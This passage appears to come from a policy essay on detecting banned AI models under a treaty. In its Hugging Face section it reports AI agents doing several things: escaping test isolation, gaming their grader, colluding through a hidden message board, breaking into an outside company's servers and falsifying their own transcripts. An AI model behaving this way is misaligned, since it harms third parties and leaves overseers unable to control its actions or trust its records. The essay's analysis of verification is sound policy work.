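Some uses of a banned model take very little time or hardware. A cyberattack can succeed in days and doesn't need thousands of agents. Designing a weapon might take longer, but the result is a document, and whoever has it can then delete the model and hand back the chips. The 200 agents that an unregistered cluster could run would write about 26 billion tokens in a month, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent the design work, although the model might not be capable of it.

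AI research is less clear-cut. Scher cites an investigation of the improved algorithms used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. A violator could therefore use a strong model to work on better training methods in a cluster that no known search would reliably find.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Scher notes that the benefits of several of the most important improvements depend on the scale of training. To learn which ideas work at scale, a violator would need more chips, which are easier to detect. So a small cluster might produce many promising ideas without producing superintelligence. Scher says it isn't publicly settled how much AI research depends on computing power.

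A model can also do harm while its owner is still testing it, before deployment.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some of them attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose website lets developers share models and data.

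*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave messages for one another in a store of software packages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

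No human told the agents to break into Hugging Face. Some of their tasks were impossible, and the agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to fool the program that graded their work. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke in mainly to find out how that program worked.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release and was testing with weaker safeguards than its public models have. The agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and had the equivalent of administrator access to several groups of servers on 12 July. They obtained a limited amount of private data.

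Those four days are a serious problem for any plan to deter violations by watching for deployment. With a 5% monthly chance of detection, a rival has about a 0.7% chance of finding the model within four days. Even a 50% monthly chance raises that to only 9%.

The attack also needed few chips by industry standards. Under the assumptions of the 10,000-agent example, 700 agents would need 56 H100s and about 70 kilowatts. The attack may have used many more chips, because the agents most involved reasoned at great length. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents across the tests, and with fewer, the message board might never have become active.

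OpenAI itself was slow to notice. An agent left a first message for others on 12 May, while the model was still being trained. One of the company's teams saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these were. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A foreign rival with satellites would hardly do better than a company with complete access to its own machines.

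Deployment might have been the safer stage. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public services would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the incident, but it fits the common practice of giving customers a more restricted system than researchers test.

One incident supports only limited conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The break-in at Hugging Face was also far less serious than a catastrophe. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so this one was probably not an anomaly.

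The episode also slightly supports the other side of the argument. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert, and a covert model that got loose could be exposed in the same way, by the damage it did to somebody else. But it was OpenAI that connected the attack to its own agents, on 20 July, and then told Hugging Face. A government in breach of a treaty would keep quiet, and the victim might only ever learn that somebody had been in its servers.

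Inspectors who arrived later might not get an accurate record either. The agents had studied how to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI responded by quarantining the model's weights, among other measures. An owner who wants to contain a model can at least try, but one caught breaking a treaty may want to spread it instead.

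At one byte per weight, the 160-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 160 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary business connection of one gigabit per second could send it abroad in about 21 minutes. Inspectors who arrive 24 hours after a call for a challenge inspection can seize the chips and watch the owner delete the file, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. Daley writes that a detection system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a banned training run only after somebody has copied the model.

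Seizing the chips still matters, because a copy of the model on a drive cannot run without chips. A state that had lost its hidden data centre would have to find other hardware while the treaty partner that had just caught it was watching. How much it would need depends on the use. The state would find it hard to replace the 800 chips needed for 10,000 agents, but not the few dozen needed for an attack.

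Publishing the weights is worse than copying them, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could hold eight copies of this one. Later controls on chips could limit how widely people ran it, but no inspection could restore the situation before the breach. The verifier would gain only a reference copy, which it could use to recognise the model on other services.

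A state that broke a treaty to get ahead has little reason to publish the model and let everyone catch up. Theft and leaks by staff seem more likely, and they can happen whatever the violator intends. A violator might also threaten to publish the model if its rivals punished it. Carrying out the threat would hurt the violator, but making it could cause rivals to hesitate.

### What late detection can still prevent

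The record of nuclear verification gives some reason to accept imperfect timing. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the systems for verifying the INF and START treaties and the test ban have had no known major failures, although they faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat. The early inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons did much worse, concentrating on declared facilities and repeatedly missing undeclared ones. Yet every secret weapon programme they missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

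Late discovery was good enough in the nuclear case because a secret plant is still a long way from a finished weapon. A rival who finds a banned AI model in use has no such warning, because the model is already finished. The comparison works better if the violator wants to use the model for something slow. If building superintelligence took two years of automated research, a 5% monthly chance of detection would give the rival a 71% chance of stopping the programme in time. If it took six months, the chance would be 26%. Watching deployment may therefore do more against a long research programme, which Scher and colleagues fear most, than against a cyberattack.

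Large facilities are also easier for the rival to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 7,700 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A violator who stayed below that threshold would have at most about 0.6% of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. They would also have slightly fewer than the 8,000 to 16,000 chips estimated earlier for an AI research programme with 10,000 agents.

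The word "reliably" is optimistic next to the other estimates. Scher and Thiergart's threshold of 50,000 chips would allow a violator about 4% of Anthropic's capacity. Either limit would keep the violator to a few per cent of a leading company's chips. That would slow it considerably if AI research depends on computing power, but much less if a small number of very capable agents can make progress mostly by thinking.

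Monitoring public AI services can also expose a secret programme through a leak. If a thief or an unhappy engineer sold a copy of the model and a reseller offered it to the public, tests of its answers could give the rival its first evidence that the programme existed. That evidence would come too late to prevent the model from being trained, but it might come in time to prevent the next one.

The case for deterrence is even stronger for commercial violators, because they need customers but cannot advertise or raise money openly without risking detection. The threat of detection won't eliminate small sellers, as the 250-chip example shows, but it does keep a covert company from growing into something like OpenAI. A state doesn't need customers, advertising or open fundraising, so a treaty that deterred every company might still fail to deter the two governments that signed it first.

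In theory, time should also help inspectors against states. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the treaty tracks every new chip, inspectors have to find only the hidden stock that existed when the treaty began. A site that can't easily replace its chips and faces a 5% risk of detection each month has less than a 5% chance of going undetected for five years.

That figure assumes every site runs the same risk, which can't be right. Suppose half of the hidden sites face a 10% risk of detection each month and the other half face none. The average risk still starts at 5%, but after two years 54% of the sites remain undetected instead of 29%, and nearly all of those face no risk. A government can't be sure which kind it has built, so deterrence depends on its guess. Officials who have approved a secret data centre probably believe they have hidden it well.
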